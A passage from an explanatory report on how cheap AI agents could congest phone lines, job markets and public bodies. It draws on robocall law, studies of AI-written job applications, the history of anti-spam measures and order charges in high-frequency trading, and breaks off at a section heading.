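The 2025 total was 10% below the 2019 peak, but 4% above the total for 2021, when authentication became compulsory for large companies. These totals include wanted calls, such as appointment reminders. Alex Quilici, YouMail's chief executive, told Pandagle (2026) in *AI Calling* that unwanted calls rose from 49% of the total in 2024 to 57% in 2025. That is an increase from about 26 billion to 30 billion, while wanted calls fell from about 27 billion to 23 billion. Unwanted calls, which the rules are meant to prevent, therefore rose by more than 15% even though the total stayed flat.

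Robocall complaints to the FTC, however, fell from 3.4 million in fiscal year 2021 to 1.1 million in 2024. Complaints can fall without any drop in calls, because people don't report calls that an app has blocked, and some stop reporting altogether. YouMail's "unwanted" category also combines scams with telemarketing. Quilici says that scammers now make fewer calls but more money, and that they have moved towards deceptive calls that feel like telemarketing. This could reduce complaints while the number of unwanted calls grows.

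The 1991 figure of 18 million Americans a day isn't comparable with YouMail's 2025 total either. Congress counted people who heard from salespeople, while YouMail's total, which works out at 144 million calls a day, includes automated calls of every kind.

Quilici thinks authentication helps only "at the margins", because scammers switch numbers, use lax phone companies and route calls through other countries. He sells a rival solution, but YouMail's totals fit his view. He also points out that phone companies earn money from the calls they carry, which gives some of them a reason not to investigate suspicious ones. Fines have done little to change this. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the FCC had imposed $208 million in robocall fines since 2015 and collected $6,790.

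Cutting off particular campaigns seems to have worked better, but other callers apparently replaced those who were cut off. Even after the car-warranty calls had almost disappeared, the total for 2022 was barely lower than for 2021, and it rose by 9% in 2023.

Courts have reduced the FCC's power over robocalls. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a rule that would have required people to consent to each company's calls separately. In June the Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that trial judges hearing private lawsuits don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 Act. The Fifth Circuit, another appeals court, used this freedom in February 2026 to hold in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control* that spoken consent is enough for recorded sales calls, although the FCC requires written consent. A judge could now also reject the FCC's ruling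 on AI voices, but this seems unlikely because a synthetic voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word.

### Do these rules fit a customer's agent?

Robocall rules mainly protect people from companies they don't want to hear from, whereas a customer's AI agent calls a company that has published its number so that customers will call. The Do Not Call registry doesn't cover business lines.

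The 1991 Act's consent rule covers some calls made by consumers' AI agents. It applies to anyone who uses an artificial voice to call a mobile phone, with no exception for consumers. A plumber who takes bookings on a mobile could in principle claim $500 from someone whose agent called without consent. The rule also covers numbers where the recipient pays for the call, such as companies' toll-free customer-service lines. It does not cover a restaurant's ordinary landline.

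The agent's user would probably argue that the business had consented. In 1992 the FCC reasoned that people who knowingly give out their number have in effect agreed to calls on it, unless they say otherwise. By that reasoning, a business that advertises its number has arguably agreed to calls from agents until it tells them to stop. If an American plumber told an AI caller never to call again, as Strauss did in London, the next call would be harder to defend. Grok Bot's terms make its users responsible for obeying robocall law, so someone who asks it to find a plumber might have to pay for an illegal call, which few users will expect.

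Caller-ID authentication doesn't tell a company whether a caller is software. Google's Call for Me feature uses the customer's own number, while Grok Bot uses a temporary one, and a phone company could correctly give either call an A rating. The customer's own number at least lets a company see repeated calls from the same account, but temporary numbers can hide them. In August 2024, the FCC proposed requiring AI callers to identify themselves, which would be more useful. The proposal would exempt artificial voices that people with speech or hearing disabilities use to make calls.

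Rules should be easier to enforce against consumer agents than against scammers, because large companies such as Google and Meta run several of the main agents and regulators know where to find them. But a call-centre security expert told Business Insider that somebody could set up calls by an agent as a hobby project. A rule that large companies follow wouldn't stop a determined hobbyist, just as the registry didn't stop fraudsters.

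One clause of the 1991 Act, 47 U.S.C. 227(b)(1)(D), does address congestion at businesses. It bans using an autodialler in such a way that "two or more telephone lines of a multi-line business are engaged simultaneously". Unlike the rules on artificial voices, it has no exception for consent. Early autodiallers could call numbers in sequence, so they could tie up every line of a company whose numbers were consecutive. AI agents waiting on hold can have the same effect. If 20 of them occupy a clinic's 20 lines, the next patient gets an engaged tone, however many receptionists are on duty.

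But the clause almost certainly doesn't apply to these agents. The Act defines an autodialler as equipment that can store or produce phone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator". In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that equipment doesn't qualify just because it stores numbers and dials them automatically. An agent calling the clinic at its user's request doesn't need a number generator.

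Even if agents did count as autodiallers, 20 patients with one agent each would each use only one line. A clinic would have to persuade a court that Google or Meta, as the operator, was the one using all 20 lines. A restaurant with a single line would get no help, because it isn't a multi-line business.

Congress could extend the clause to artificial voices and make operators responsible for following it. Google would then have to queue its users' calls to the clinic and make them one at a time. This would keep lines open for people making their own calls, and nobody would lose the right to call. It wouldn't reduce the receptionists' work, because all 20 requests would still reach them eventually. It could also delay urgent calls. A patient in severe pain might wait behind 19 routine bookings unless Google asked its users how urgent their calls were and could trust the answers. One call at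 a time would be much too strict for a bank with thousands of lines. The limit would have to be a share of the lines, and the bank would have to tell operators how many it had.

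## What happens in markets where applying and asking become free?

Economists call hiring, renting and dating matching markets because each side has to choose the other, whereas a shop sells a kettle to anyone who pays for it. Choosing takes time. Suppose 100 people want 100 similar jobs. If each person applies for two, employers read 200 applications. If each applies for 20, employers read 2,000 and still fill only 100 jobs. Some of the matches may be better, but employers also waste interviews on people who are about to accept another offer.

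Alvin Roth, who won a Nobel prize for his work on such markets, listed congestion among three failures that a marketplace has to manage. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a paper on freight markets, cites him and a 2021 study by Arnosti and colleagues. That study showed that too many applications can destroy much of a matching platform's value, and that limiting or redirecting them can restore it.

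In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to greatly reduce the costs of using markets. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the costs of finding prices, negotiating and writing contracts help explain why firms exist. An agent can collect many quotes at once and keep many negotiations going for months. In one of the paper's examples, an agent starts negotiating in January 2026 over rentals for summer 2027. Landlords would then hear from far more people, most of whom would rent elsewhere.

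Shahidi and colleagues warn that tailored job applications, once they are easy to produce, could flood employers, raising the cost of screening and making it harder to pick the right person. More recruiters could read the extra applications, but they would still learn less from each letter if a chatbot had written most of them.

### A larger pile

Some of the best data on both harms come from Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short online jobs. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications.

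| Average | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer probably looked at | 12 | 17 |
| Price cut with the same effect as a better-tailored application | $26 | $11–15 |

Employers looked at five more applications per job, but the number they probably ignored rose from about 17 to 46. Galdin and Silbert inferred this mainly from clicks, assuming, for example, that an employer who opened the tenth application on the list had seen the nine above it. The site ranks applicants mostly by reputation, so newcomers are the most likely to go unread.

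Each application's chance of success fell by 55%, as expected when twice as many applications compete for each job. This doesn't show that AI caused the rise in applications. The number of applicants grew by 46%, while the average applicant sent only 23% more applications. Chatbots may have attracted people who used to struggle to write a proposal, but the site could also have gained users for other reasons.

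*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same site around April 2023, when the site gave some paying members a button that writes their applications. The volume of applications didn't increase much, perhaps because the site limits how many bids each member can send. Free members could send six a month, and members on the cheapest plan with the button could send 100. Where no such limit exists, the increase could be much larger. Cui and colleagues cite a press report that applications on LinkedIn rose by 45% in a year.

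Applying for jobs had been getting easier for decades before that. *Job Search Technology, Selection, and Hiring* (Bagga and Mann, 2026) reports that in 1979–80, about 70% of unemployed Americans who applied for jobs sent only one to three applications in four weeks. By 2021–22, almost 20% sent 20 or more. Employers also assigned more people to screening. Human resources specialists rose from 4% of workers in business and financial occupations in 1998 to nearly 9% in 2024. Yet for a given number of vacancies and unemployed people, American employers now make about half as many hires as they did five decades ago.

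Bagga and Mann's explanation is that employers with more applicants become pickier and keep vacancies open for longer. They model what happens when applying becomes easier, as it did between the late 1990s and the late 2010s. In the model, applications per vacancy nearly double, the share that succeed falls from 8% to 3%, and nobody ends up better off. Workers apply twice as often, but the more productive find jobs no faster, and the average spell of unemployment for the less productive grows from five months to eight.

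The evidence for this explanation is suggestive: industries that advertise more of their jobs online saw larger falls in hiring efficiency, but they also differ in many other ways. Bagga and Mann expect AI to continue the trend. They estimate that less informative applications offset about half the effect of the further fall in application costs, but that employers still become more selective.

### A less informative letter

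In Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, employers can learn about a candidate from an action that good candidates find easier than bad ones do. Ordeals are supposed to sort benefit claimants in a similar way. Galdin and Silbert tested whether job applications worked like this by having a language model score them on nine criteria, such as whether the writer had read the job description and understood the task. They measured effort as the time between opening the job post and applying.

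Before ChatGPT, on a site where workers bid for jobs, those who spent longer on their applications tailored them better and, if hired, were more likely to complete the job successfully. When applications were scored for tailoring, a score one standard deviation above average raised the chance of winning as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. By 2024, the same advantage was worth only as much as bidding $11 to $15 less, and a high score no longer predicted successful work. Among applications written with the site's AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time on average.

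Cui and colleagues studied 5.8 million bids from the months before and after the tool's launch. The link between tailored letters and callbacks weakened by 52%, while the link between reputation and callbacks strengthened by 22%. Even among letters written without the tool, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36%. Some of these writers may have used ChatGPT instead, but anyone who still wrote their own letters lost part of the reward for tailoring because employers couldn't reliably tell their letters from AI-written ones. This loss is an externality, and it would occur even if employers had time to read every application.

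It is less clear how much this changes who gets hired. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which applications reveal nothing about ability beyond the applicant's record. In that market, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fall by 5%, but the total benefit to workers and employers falls by only 1%, partly because workers no longer spend time writing.

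Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages in the five months after the launch, and suggest that employers successfully switched to judging applicants by their work histories. This is compatible with the simulation, which mainly changes who gets each job, not how many jobs employers fill. But work histories may be a poor substitute for letters, because Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics employers can see, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the variation in ability.

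Applications can stay informative even when jobseekers get help with writing them. In an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers, those who got algorithmic help with their CVs were 8% more likely to get hired (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025, *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers’ resumes increases hires*). The researchers found no evidence that the employers who hired them were less satisfied. They argue that clearer writing helps employers see the ability jobseekers already have.

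This result may differ because a CV is mostly a record written once, while a tailored letter showed effort on one particular job. Before ChatGPT, employers on Freelancer.com rewarded tailoring but not general polish. SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026) summarises similar findings from experiments at Tilburg University. ChatGPT improved letters, mostly in their generic parts, but didn't improve the writers' chances, because recruiters cared more about personal motivation and clarity.

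Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, work out how employers should respond. In their model, applications become less useful when some people are much better than others at producing impressive ones, for reasons unrelated to the job. As this gap widens, applications add little, however employers use them, and the best policy approaches hiring on credentials and work history alone. That saves everyone time but shuts out good people without a record.

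They therefore propose two tracks. Employers would hire people with strong records without asking for a letter, and let some of those just below the cutoff try to qualify through a demanding written application. The second track would fill fewer jobs as the gap widened. They also assume in the model that skill at improving an application is unrelated to skill at the job, which is doubtful where the job involves using AI.

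### Employers can flood jobseekers too

Agents can also make it too easy to advertise a job. In June and July 2023, a large online labour market randomly chose some new employers and offered them an AI-written first draft of their job post. Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, found that these employers were 19% more likely than the rest to post a job and spent 44% less time writing it, but made no more hires. The extra posts came from employers who were less serious about hiring. The AI-assisted posts were also more generic, so jobseekers found it harder to tell which were worth answering.

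The experiment covered about 182,000 employers. An earlier draft of the paper, *More, but Worse* (2024), counted 106,565 extra applications that led to no additional hires. The AI saved an employer three or four minutes per post, but the overall welfare loss per post was six times the value of that time. Because access to the AI was random, the experiment is stronger evidence of an externality than the before-and-after comparisons from Freelancer.com. Wiles suggested to MIT Sloan that employers could pay 10 cents or a dollar to post a job.

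### A simulated market where everyone has an agent

Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, a March 2026 essay, describes a simulated market in which customers look for contractors. Customers differ in how much they care about six attributes of a contractor, and a match forms if both sides value it enough. AI helped at first, because a language model could read customers' own descriptions of what they wanted and find better matches than a standard form did. But when every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests, the share they answered fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%.

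The simulated contractors sent fewer replies in total as more requests arrived, so a fixed capacity to reply can't explain all of the fall in the reply rate. In the original market, they sent 48 replies for every 100 requests. With five times as many requests, they replied to 2%, or ten out of 500. If they had kept sending 48 replies, the rate would have fallen only to about 10%. The essay attributes the congestion to the computing power needed to respond, but doesn't explain why replies fall so far.

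Something similar could happen to people if sorting requests takes time away from answering them. Suppose a contractor has 22 minutes a day for requests, and each takes one minute to open and ten more to answer. If two arrive, the contractor can answer both. If ten arrive and the contractor opens them all, there is time to answer only one, and with 20 there is time for none.

A real contractor would open two requests and ignore the rest. If each customer writes to ten contractors, and each contractor randomly picks two of its ten requests to answer, customers receive two replies on average, but about one in nine receives none. This is much milder than the simulated collapse. The Freelancer.com data also suggest that private recipients cope better, since employers there looked at more applications when the number doubled. Courts and benefits offices usually have a legal duty to deal with every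 request, so the simulation may describe them better than it describes contractors.

The collapse also depends on agents not having to pay for the attention they use. Adding prices to the simulation let agents show how strongly they wanted a match, and the market recovered most of the lost welfare. Prices also reduce the number of messages. If 100 customers each contact 100 contractors, they send 10,000 messages, but if everyone deals with a central exchange, a few hundred are enough. However, prices work less well in matching markets such as hiring, where people care who they deal with. They probably did so well in the simulation because six numbers captured everything a customer wanted.

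### When recipients use agents as well

The simulated contractors have agents that answer for them, but those agents have limited capacity. A real contractor could buy more computing power if replies brought in enough work. Reply rates would then recover, but contractors would have no more time than before for site visits or repairs. Customers would therefore get more quotes but wait just as long for the work.

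In hiring, AI can conduct some of the interviews as well as read applications. Interviewing thousands of applicants would be far too expensive with human staff, and an interview can reveal things that a letter no longer does. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 37,000 applicants for a junior developer job to either ordinary CV screening or an AI video interview. People then interviewed the finalists. Five months later, finalists from the AI route were 17 percentage points more likely to have found a job elsewhere, though there were too few finalists to estimate the difference precisely.

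Recruiters' current defences are often cruder. Those interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) said they turned to automated filters and gut feeling as AI-assisted applications increased. They distrusted CVs that matched the job description too closely, which could also count against applicants who really were a close match.

When candidates and employers both use agents, hiring may depend partly on luck. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compares ordinary AI screening of CVs with a process in which the candidate's agent talks to the employer's. The two methods passed similar numbers of applications but not the same ones, and some choices changed when the researchers ran the process again. Rejected candidates would then have a reason to keep reapplying through their agents. Candidates may also gain by choosing the right chatbot, since *AI evaluators favor job applications written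 by certain AI models* (2026) reports a preference unrelated to the candidate's quality.

Some people respond to AI screening by not applying. In *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, an experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, participation was about a quarter lower when they learned that AI would do the matching. That means fewer applications, but the people who stay away aren't necessarily the weakest candidates.

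Shahidi and colleagues think agents could also make better market rules practical. Under a method called deferred acceptance, candidates apply to their first choice, and each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the others. Rejected candidates apply to their next choice and employers reconsider, until no rejected candidate has anywhere left to apply. Candidates do best by ranking jobs honestly, and employers don't lose their chosen candidates to rivals at the last minute. Few markets use the method because people would have to rank far too many options, but an agent could draw up the ranking from a description of what its user wants.

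The employer's ranking would still be limited by the information behind it. Strange Loop Canon cites a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI stand-ins represent people imperfectly. In that model, if enough traits matter, meeting two people in person leads to a better match than searching an unlimited number of stand-ins. An employer hiring for such a job would gain more from a second interview than from ranking a thousand more applicants.

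## What did the fight against email spam show?

Email spam is the best-measured case of messages that are almost free to send but take up other people's time. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of harm for each dollar of revenue, and the true ratio must have been higher because the cost estimate leaves out other countries. They add that the cost would have been much higher if firms hadn't invested in anti-spam technology.

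### How one sale in 12.5 million can pay

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how often spam leads to a sale by infiltrating Storm, a working botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent spam on its owners' orders. The orders passed through intermediary machines, and the researchers ran eight of these. They changed the links in the outgoing spam so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. They counted a sale when a visitor went on to the purchase page.

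In 26 days, almost 350 million pharmacy emails produced 28 sales, or one per 12.5 million messages. The orders would have brought in $2,731.88. The researchers handled only about 1.5% of the Storm botnet's traffic, so they estimated that the whole botnet could earn about $3.5 million a year from pharmacy spam. The sample of 28 sales is small, and the researchers warn strongly against applying their rates to other kinds of spam.

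A mass mailing makes money when the chance of a sale times the profit per sale exceeds the cost of a message. If a sender keeps $50 per sale and a printed advertisement costs 25 cents to produce and post, the sender needs one sale per 200 advertisements to break even. Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million emails, so a client with the same profit per sale would need only one sale per 625,000 emails.

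Storm's pharmacy emails produced one sale per 12.5 million messages. At that rate, a $50 profit per sale covers only $4 per million messages, a twentieth of the going rate. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's owners were probably advertising the pharmacy themselves, on computers they had hijacked, and that their main expense was the work of two or three good programmers. The researchers found this encouraging, because spammers with such thin margins may be vulnerable to new defences.

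### A law that spammers ignored

The CAN-SPAM Act, which President Bush signed in December 2003, regulated unsolicited commercial email without banning it. Senders had to use honest subject lines and real return addresses, and label adult content. The Act also overrode state laws, including new ones in California and Virginia that allowed large fines. Six months later, the filtering company Brightmail estimated that 65% of all email was spam.

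In *An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication*, Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2004) expected the Act to fail because enforcement is expensive and many spammers were already abroad. They quote Timothy Muris, then chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who said he would advise people "not to waste their time and effort" on a proposed do-not-email list like the one for phone calls, since most spammers already ignored the law.

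People protected themselves from spam by becoming harder to reach. In a survey of 2,200 people that Loder and colleagues cite, 73% avoided giving out their email address and 69% avoided putting it on the web. Hiding their addresses also kept away messages they would have wanted. A council that removes its phone number from its website to avoid calls from AI agents would also become harder for residents to reach.

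### Making the sender's computer work

In 1992, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that, instead of charging senders money, email systems should require their computers to solve a puzzle before sending each message. The puzzle would be slow to solve but quick to check, an approach now known as proof-of-work. In the best-known version, hashcash, the sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number, and feeds them into a function that produces an unpredictable string of ones and zeros. It keeps changing the number until the string begins with enough zeros. Getting twenty zeros takes about a million attempts on average, but the recipient needs only one calculation to check the answer. The sender can't reuse the answer, because it is valid for only one address and a short time.

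Proof-of-work requires the sender to solve a puzzle for each message, which takes little effort for one message but a great deal for a million. The puzzle must be hard enough to stop spammers without stopping everyone else. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated in two ways how hard it would have to be.

They first assumed that spammers buy their own computers. A machine cost about $1 a day to run, including its purchase price, and a spammer with 100 machines might want to make $1 a day in profit from each. Spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents per email, and clients with high profit margins could afford to pay that again. At that price, a machine would have to send 2,000 emails a day to bring in $2. Each puzzle has to take 43 seconds to hold a machine to that number.

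But spammers can steal computing time instead of buying it. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million hijacked machines, which was plausible because a single virus had recently infected about that many. People were sending about 25 billion legitimate emails a day. To reduce spam to 1% of that number, the puzzle would have to take each hijacked machine 346 seconds per email, limiting it to 250 emails a day.

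The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, which Laurie and Clayton exempted. At 346 seconds of computing each, these would take almost six hours. Many honest senders are also far from average. In one day's records from about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider, the two limits would have left 0.6% and 1.6% of customers unable to send some of their mail. A spammer's machines can solve puzzles all night, but if customers switched on their computers only shortly before sending, the limits would have inconvenienced 5% and 13% of them.

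Dwork later agreed that hijacked computers made the idea unusable, according to a commentary on CircleID, a website about internet policy. The commentary also describes a proposal by the researchers Camp and Liu to combine puzzles with a record of each sender's past behaviour. Laurie and Clayton had expected such hybrids to be complex and fragile.

Proof-of-work would be even less useful against AI agents that pursue valuable claims. At Laurie and Clayton's prices, a puzzle that takes 346 seconds of computing costs about 0.4 cents to solve, which is more than a spammer who earned a few dollars per million messages could have afforded on each one. Loosemore's council tax appeal would already have cost about 12p in computing, roughly forty times as much as the puzzle, and he considered that almost free.

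### A deposit that the reader can keep

Loder and colleagues proposed an "attention bond", a deposit that a stranger puts at risk to get a message read. It works as follows:

1. A stranger sends an email. The recipient's mail server holds it and replies with the size of the bond, which the recipient has chosen in advance.
2. The sender deposits that amount with an escrow service, an independent company that holds the money.
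3. The server delivers the email.
4. The recipient reads it and decides whether to keep the bond. If the recipient does nothing, the money goes back to the sender after a set time.
5. The recipient can add the sender to a list of people who no longer need a bond.

The expected cost of sending a message is the bond times the chance of losing it. Suppose the bond is 10 cents. Old friends who lose it once in a hundred messages pay 0.1 cents per message on average, while a spammer who loses it 99 times in a hundred pays 9.9 cents. A spammer who makes $50 per sale needs one sale for every 505 messages to break even. Mass mailing is no longer profitable, but a company that knows who wants its product can still write to strangers.

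Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, show that a bond can do better than a filter that blocks every email the recipient doesn't want and nothing else. Suppose a market researcher's email is worth 50 cents to the researcher but wastes 10 cents' worth of the recipient's time. The filter would block it. If the researcher instead posts a 20-cent bond, and the recipient reads the email and keeps the bond, the researcher is 30 cents better off and the recipient 10 cents.

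A bond can also do better than a flat charge on every email. If a message is worth two cents to the sender and a dollar to the recipient, a five-cent charge stops the sender from sending it, but a five-cent bond doesn't, as long as the sender expects to get it back.

But recipients who can keep the money may ask for too much. Suppose strangers want to send someone 200 emails, whose values to their senders are spread evenly between zero and 40 cents. Each email takes 10 cents' worth of time to read, and on average the contents are worth nothing to the recipient. The table applies Loder and colleagues' formulas to a recipient who keeps every bond.

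| Bond | Emails sent | Senders' gain | Recipient's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | $40.00 | −$20.00 | $20.00 |
| 10 cents | 150 | $22.50 | $0 | $22.50 |
| 25 cents | 75 | $5.63 | $11.25 | $16.88 |

A 10-cent bond equals the harm that each email does, so it acts as a corrective toll and gives senders and the recipient the largest combined benefit. The recipient does best with a 25-cent bond, but that leaves the two sides together worse off than free email would. For the same reason, Naor's revenue-seeking agency overcharged people in a queue.

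Loder and colleagues think recipients would often return bonds anyway. Someone known for keeping them would hear from fewer strangers, including useful ones, and returning a bond shows that the recipient wants to hear more. They admit that choosing a bond and deciding when to keep it could be complicated. They also mention a version in which unreturned bonds go to a charity or the government, so recipients don't profit from them.

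There is some evidence that people respond to charges for email. In a 2003 experiment that Loder and colleagues describe, senders who had to pay postage sent fewer messages and chose recipients more carefully. However, recipients didn't treat a paid stamp as a sign that a message was worth reading.

### Why filters won

Filters spread because the receiving side can install them without senders' cooperation. A bond works only if unknown senders have escrow accounts, and they have little reason to open one until many recipients demand bonds. A recipient who demands them early mostly loses mail. Loder and colleagues recognised that sign-up would be a barrier and that escrow companies might create incompatible systems. They also warned that a virus could spend the money of people whose computers it had infected, so hijacked machines would have been a problem for bonds as well as for puzzles.

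Early filters looked for forbidden words, while later ones learned from examples of spam and wanted mail. If a word appears in 20% of spam and 0.5% of wanted mail, and both kinds arrive in equal numbers, a message containing the word is 40 times as likely to be spam as not. The filter combines such odds for many words. Spammers responded by misspelling words. Loder and colleagues cite an estimate that there are more than 600 billion billion ways to disguise the word "Viagra", and internet providers reported that some spammers adapted to new filters within two hours.

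Filters still worked well enough to keep email usable. Kanich and colleagues also had Storm send its pharmacy spam to test accounts. About one message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. These results come from one campaign, so they don't show which service was best.

Spam filters protected readers but didn't reduce the amount of spam that mail servers had to process. If a filter stops four messages in five, a spammer has to send five to reach one reader, and can do this for almost nothing on hijacked computers. Estimates of daily spam rose from about 47 billion messages in 2004 to more than 120 billion by 2008. Something similar could happen if a public body rejected requests automatically, because an AI agent could keep rewording and resending a rejected request until it got through.

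Mail providers also judge the sender. They share blacklists of addresses that have sent spam, which pushed spammers towards hijacked computers with clean records. A blacklist doesn't help much if a banned sender can easily get a new address, so newcomers have to earn trust. Distrusting newcomers is usually justified for email, because a computer sending mail for the first time is at least 95% likely to be sending spam, according to the CircleID commentary.

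A sender's record is useful only if nobody else can use the sender's name. Email now has three standards to help prevent this impersonation. SPF lets the owner of a domain, such as a company's web address, list the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a digital signature. DMARC checks that the domain verified by at least one of these methods matches the one the reader sees, and lets the domain's owner say what should happen to mail that fails. Like caller-ID authentication, these standards help show who sent a message, but not whether anyone wants it.

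Large providers have since made these standards compulsory for bulk mail. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* states that, since February 2024, anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts must authenticate them, avoid sending unwanted mail and make it easy to unsubscribe, with a one-click option for marketing messages. If recipients report more than 0.3% of a sender's messages (15 in 5,000) as spam, Google won't help the sender with delivery problems. In November 2025, Google began rejecting more of the mail that breaks its rules.

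Senders can't easily avoid the threshold. Google adds together all mail from the same primary domain, and anyone who qualifies once as a bulk sender stays one permanently, according to Bird, a company that sends messages for businesses. Yahoo has a similar complaint limit and gives senders two days to remove people who unsubscribe, according to GMass, which sells software for sending bulk email. Microsoft followed with similar rules in May 2025, according to *Google and Yahoo Bulk Sender Requirements*, an online checklist.

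These rules work a little like an attention bond without money. A company builds a good reputation before it writes to strangers, and readers can damage that reputation by reporting its messages as spam. Readers don't need an escrow account to do this, and they earn nothing from it, so they have no financial reason to penalise senders unfairly. The rules work on businesses with a reputation to protect, which also had the most reason to obey CAN-SPAM. A criminal who takes over an honest company's account can still pass every authentication check until complaints arrive.

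### Would the same methods work for courts and agencies?

People can delete spam unread, and spam filters do this automatically. Private recipients of agents' messages can ignore them too. Employers on Freelancer.com leave most applications unopened, and a restaurant can hang up on a booking bot. But a court or benefits office usually has to answer, and people can challenge it if it doesn't.

Agents' requests are also much more likely than spam to deserve an answer. If an office gets 1,000 requests, three-quarters of them valid, as in the Pennsylvania food stamp trial, and its filter rejects 5% of the valid ones, about 38 people lose something they were entitled to. A valid email that gets filtered out is usually still in the spam folder, and the sender can phone instead, but a family whose housing claim is filtered out may not find out until the rent is overdue.

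An office could still use a filter to sort requests, for example by grouping near-identical consultation responses or moving urgent claims to the front of the queue. A mistake would then delay a valid claim instead of rejecting it. This would save less work than a spam filter does, because somebody would still have to decide every case.

Distrust of newcomers would be especially unfair in a court. Apparent newcomers filed most of the complaints that looked AI-written in Cohen-Sasson's sample, but people rarely need a court, so a judge can infer almost nothing about whether a claim is sound from the lack of a past record. A long record of meritless cases is more informative, and courts already use such records when they order some litigants to ask permission before suing.

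Public bodies can identify the people who contact them more easily than email providers can identify spammers. A spammer can register a new domain in minutes, but a benefits office knows who its claimants are, and a homeowner can't make up a second home in order to file another appeal. This advantage disappears where the law allows anonymous requests, as Australian freedom-of-information law does.

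Bonds in their original form are a poor fit for public services. Loder and colleagues themselves say that bonds may be wrong for addresses where any barrier to senders is unacceptable, such as anonymous tip lines. Someone whose benefits have stopped may not have the money for a deposit, even if they are likely to get it back. An agency that could keep deposits would profit from rejecting claims, so the money would have to go elsewhere, and someone independent would have to decide who forfeits a deposit. Courts that charge fees and deposits already face some of these problems.

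Bulk-sender rules would miss most personal agents too. If a million people each have an agent that sends ten emails a day to public bodies, officials receive ten million messages a day, but no sender comes near 5,000. The emails would pass authentication and come from real people's accounts with no history of complaints. Counting all of one company's agents as a single sender would catch them, but it would treat a million unrelated people as one spammer.

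Email providers also had a reason to protect recipients. Gmail's users read the mail it delivers, and they may leave if it lets in too much spam. The companies that run AI agents mainly serve the people making requests. A council that receives those requests is not their customer, and it has no equivalent of the "report spam" button that would make those companies lose business.

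## Did limits on high-frequency trading orders work?

A stock exchange has to process every order it accepts, because any of them might lead to a trade, whereas email providers can discard unwanted messages. High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, send huge numbers of orders and cancel most of them. *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) reports that American markets handled about five million trades and quotes a day in 2000 and up to five million a second at peak times in late 2012. Several exchanges and regulators have responded by charging for orders, so economists can compare trading before and after the charges began.

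Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, a list of offers waiting for someone to accept them. Suppose the book for a share shows one trader willing to buy 500 shares at £10.00 and another willing to sell 500 at £10.02. These offers are called limit orders or quotes. Anyone who wants the share immediately can send a market order and pay £10.02. The 2p gap is the bid-ask spread, and an investor who buys and then sells straight away loses 2p per share.

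Market makers are firms that keep quotes open to both buy and sell a share, and try to earn the spread between the two prices. Their main risk is a stale quote, meaning one with an out-of-date price. If news raises the share's value to £10.10 while a market maker still offers 500 shares at £10.02, the first trader to buy them gains £40 at the market maker's expense. Market makers therefore cancel and replace their quotes whenever something relevant changes, such as the price of a similar share. In Malinova and colleagues' Canadian data, the average trader in the busiest group sent 250,000 messages a day and made about 5,000 trades, or about 50 messages per trade.

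Some cancelled orders are dishonest. A trader might post large orders only to mislead others about demand, or flood the exchange to slow rivals. It is hard to say how common this is. In *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, Friederich and Payne (2015) knew of only three successful prosecutions of high-frequency traders.

### Who bears the cost of all these messages?

The exchange and everyone who follows its prices need enough computing power and bandwidth for the busiest moments. The head of the Oslo Stock Exchange said when announcing a charge in 2012 that excessive orders cause "indirect costs that the whole market has to bear". Orders can also wait behind other orders, as callers do in a phone queue, although the delay is usually far too short for a person to notice.

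Stale quotes create a different cost. When one appears, the market maker's cancellation races against other firms' orders to buy, and only the first message to arrive counts. If the market maker is one of ten equally fast firms in the race, its cancellation arrives first only one time in ten. Each firm has a reason to pay for a faster connection, but when they all do, the odds stay the same. Two litigants who both use AI to write more pages face the same problem. Market makers recover their losses from ordinary investors by widening the spread.

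However, rapid updating also benefits investors. A market maker who can replace a quote quickly loses less to stale prices and can offer a narrower spread. Cancelled orders can therefore be useful, and a charge on messages can make trading better or worse depending on which messages it discourages.

### How the charge works

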